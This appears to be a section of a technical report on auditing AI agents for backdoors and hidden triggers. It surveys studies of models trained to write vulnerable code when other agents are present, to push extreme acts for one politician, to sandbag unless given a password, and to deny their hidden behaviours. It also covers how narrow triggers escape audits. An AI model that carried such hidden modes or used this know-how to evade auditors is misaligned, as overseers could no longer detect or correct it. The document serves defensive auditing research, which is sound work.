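The shortest trigger an auditor finds may not be the one somebody planted. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that parts of a trigger phrase often work too, and that a single token is enough in some models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different trigger words also produced harmful replies, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. The audit report should therefore present the trigger as one that works, without claiming that it is the original.

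Other hidden modes respond only to a narrow set of conditions. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held suitable extreme views. A 7-billion-parameter model misbehaved on 22% of new prompts that nearly met these conditions, but on only 1.5% when its training data included similar near misses with normal replies. When a mode is trained this carefully, a small change in the meaning of a message can make the behaviour disappear, which an auditor could mistake for a failed replication.

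Wang and Mannby's *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) has a good example of controls. They trained a model to write vulnerable code when its prompt suggested that it was working with other AI agents. To find out what the model was reacting to, they kept the programming task fixed and changed only the description of the setting.

| Setting described in the prompt | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| One agent, with human review | 0 of 108 |
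| One agent, without human review | 0 of 108 |
| One agent, with multi-agent jargon | 0 of 108 |
| Several agents, with human review | 105 of 108 |
| Several agents, without human review | about 108 of 108 |

The jargon alone had no effect, so the trigger was not a particular set of words. Human review also made almost no difference. An auditor who compared only the first and last rows could not have ruled out either explanation.

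### Chance findings and ordinary sensitivity

An auditor who examines many sequences will find some that look suspicious by chance. Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake in 1% of runs, whatever the customer writes, and the auditor tests 1,000 sequences 30 times each. The probability of three or more mistakes in 30 runs is 0.33%, so about three sequences will produce at least three mistakes without any trigger.

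The simplest correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. For a total risk of 5% over 1,000 sequences, each sequence is allowed a risk of 0.005%. The auditor would then need to see five mistakes in 30 runs before treating a sequence as suspicious, and could miss a weak trigger.

It is usually better to retest only the few most suspicious sequences, using new runs. With four candidates, each test may have a 1.25% risk of a false positive, and three mistakes in 30 new runs are enough to confirm a candidate. The old runs must not count towards the total, because the auditor used them to pick the sequences.

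One confirmed case is enough to prove that the agent can take a forbidden action, such as giving a refund to a stranger. The auditor then needs the statistics only to show that the status requests made the action more likely.

LLMs also change their answers in response to wording, tone and length when nobody has planted a trigger. An effect that depends on one exact sentence, or appears equally in an unrelated model, is probably ordinary sensitivity. A trigger is more likely if the effect is large, occurs with the same prompt element across many wordings and tasks, and is absent from the reference.

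The reference helps most when the effect is small. Suppose *sss* raises wrong approvals from 1% to 6% in the agent and from 1% to 5% in the reference, which is the same agent with another company's model. Most of the increase then seems to come from something the two agents share, such as the prompt. If the reference stayed at 1%, the original agent's LLM would be the most likely cause.

These signs are not decisive. Lamerton and Roger's models misbehaved in about 70% of the conversations that met their condition, so a planted mode may not appear every time its condition is met. Untrained models can also appear to have a hidden mode. When an automated auditor that had been given both the politician and the condition steered the conversation, the smallest untrained model gave replies that looked loyal in 70% of conversations.

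Swapping in other politicians' names was a useful control. With fixed prompts that disclosed everything, the trained 7B model showed loyal behaviour in 18% of replies about its own politician and in 4% to 8% of replies about each of four others.

### Testing the audit itself

Before relying on a clean result, an auditor should test whether the method detects planted triggers. For the refund agent, a colleague could build versions with triggers of one, two, three, five and ten status requests, some in the tool code and some trained into the LLM. The set should also include clean agents and decoys whose behaviour depends on history in a harmless way, such as the lock-out after three failed identity checks. The auditor shouldn't know how many agents of each kind there are.

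For each agent, the auditor would submit a verdict and, if it is positive, a sequence that reproduces the behaviour. The results would give a detection rate for each trigger length and a false-alarm rate for the clean agents and decoys. The detection rate should drop once triggers are longer than the tests can cover, and a later audit report needs to state that length.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, show why decoys matter. A red team trained five models, two of which deliberately did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign decoys with harmless oddities, such as a fondness for double negatives. After 160 hours, a blue team of three or four people had classified one model correctly. It had flagged all three decoys and missed one of the two underperforming models. After another 80 hours, in which it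 was allowed to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

In Wang and Mannby's study, a blind LLM auditor read 36 outputs and judged whether the model had a hidden policy. It answered yes in all ten runs on the trained model and in nine of ten on the clean one, but it named the correct trigger in nine runs on the trained model and in none on the clean one. A test of an audit method should therefore give no credit for suspecting a hidden policy without identifying its trigger. Model learning has an advantage here because every finding comes with a sequence that others can replay.

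If the auditor is an AI system, the organisers also have to stop it from looking up the answer. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra examined medical prediction models with planted flaws. The auditor could only send queries, and the error messages revealed nothing about the layer that contained the flaw. The researchers saved every tool call and used a program to count the calls in which GPT-6 Astra tried to look inside the model.

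The clean agents should be as varied as those the auditor will meet in practice. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) raised no false alarms on clean models trained with one recipe, but it flagged two of six clean models trained with other settings. Rescaling the measurements removed these false alarms.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If an auditor detects 18 of 20 planted triggers, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, the auditor needs to test 59 clean agents and get no false alarms.

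If hidden modes are rare, an audit with a low false-alarm rate can still flag mostly clean agents. Suppose one agent in 100 has a hidden mode, and the audit detects 90% of these agents but also flags 5% of clean ones. Only about 15% of the flagged agents would have a hidden mode. The confirmation steps matter because they can remove many of the false alarms.

### What other audits have detected

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the benchmarks here. It consists of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it. An investigator LLM, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

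| Tools available in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Conversations by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Search with many varied reply openings | 51.6% |
| Search with many simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Search with many texts for the model to complete | 58.0% |
| Steering the model's internal values towards honesty | 22.3% |

The automated prompt searches did best, but mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. For models trained on example conversations and then strongly trained not to confess, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools for examining a model's internals helped with some models but worsened the results for others. Current models would probably investigate better than Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. The scores also don't measure false alarms,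 because every model had something to find.

Nobody seems to have tried active model learning on these models, so there is no detection rate to compare. The method also wouldn't suit many of the behaviours. For example, constant flattery has no trigger, so a state machine would reveal nothing more than reading a few replies would.

Model learning could help with behaviours that build up during a conversation. One of the 14 behaviours is enthusiasm that rises sharply as the chat goes on. Petri's summaries described it directly, but the investigators mistook it for an attempt to please the user. A learned machine that recorded enthusiasm in its outputs would show the increase from turn to turn.

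Narrow triggers are much harder for conversational audits to find. Lamerton and Roger tried five kinds of fixed prompt on their secretly loyal models. The detection rate was 0% when the auditor did not know the politician, even if the prompts disclosed the condition that activated the loyalty. When the auditor knew the politician but not the condition, the best detection rate was 17%. Model learning would probably fail here too, unless somebody thought to include an input symbol for a user with the particular extreme views that activate the loyalty.

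If the auditor has the weights, examining the model's internals can work better. Microsoft's scanner makes a model repeat fragments of its training data, looks for recurring phrases and tests them as triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious response and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Microsoft notes that triggers are harder to reconstruct when the output they produce varies, as with insecure code.

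*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) presents a method that can also find triggers based on meaning. A public model is trained to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Other prompts are then ranked by how much the two models still differ, since the public model has had no chance to learn the hidden behaviour. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also rank highly, so the auditor can guess the trigger's subject without knowing the exact trigger.

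They scored the top ten of 518 groups of prompts on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order gets about 0.01. A trigger based on obsessive love of Harry Potter scored 0.74, a fixed code word 0.34, and a trigger that required two conditions at once 0.32. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers, so an auditor with a less suitable collection might do worse.

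Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, have scored even higher. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites an AUROC above 0.99 for telling triggered prompts from normal ones. But a probe can flag a trigger only when somebody sends it, so it is more useful for monitoring than for searching. In Taylor and colleagues' game, the probes also gave false alarms on harmless oddities.

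*LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control what the model did. To show that a feature controls the hidden behaviour, the auditor has to switch it off and see whether the behaviour stops.

The table matches each method to the triggers it seems to suit. The entries for model learning are inferences from protocols and from how the method works.

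| Method | Suits | Likely to miss | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active model learning | Orders and counts of events, tool results, memory from earlier sessions | Unknown phrases, gradual changes in quality | A copy that can be reset |
| Automated conversations | Behaviour that appears in many ordinary chats | Narrow conditions, long sequences | Chat |
| Automated prompt search | Behaviour that the model can be led to describe or act out | Behaviour learned from examples and trained against confession | Chat, and sometimes control of the raw prompt |
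| Trigger reconstruction | Fixed phrases with a fixed response | Variable responses, triggers in tools or memory | Weights |
| Comparison of internals | Phrases and topics that affect the LLM | Triggers in tools or memory, backdoors shared with the reference | Weights and a clean reference |

The auditor can also use the results of one method in another. A scan of the weights might turn up a suspicious phrase, and a prompt search might suggest that the model treats requests from other agents differently. The auditor can make the phrase and a request from another agent input symbols. The learner can then determine whether the phrase has to come before or after some other event, how often it has to occur, and whether its effect lasts into the next session.
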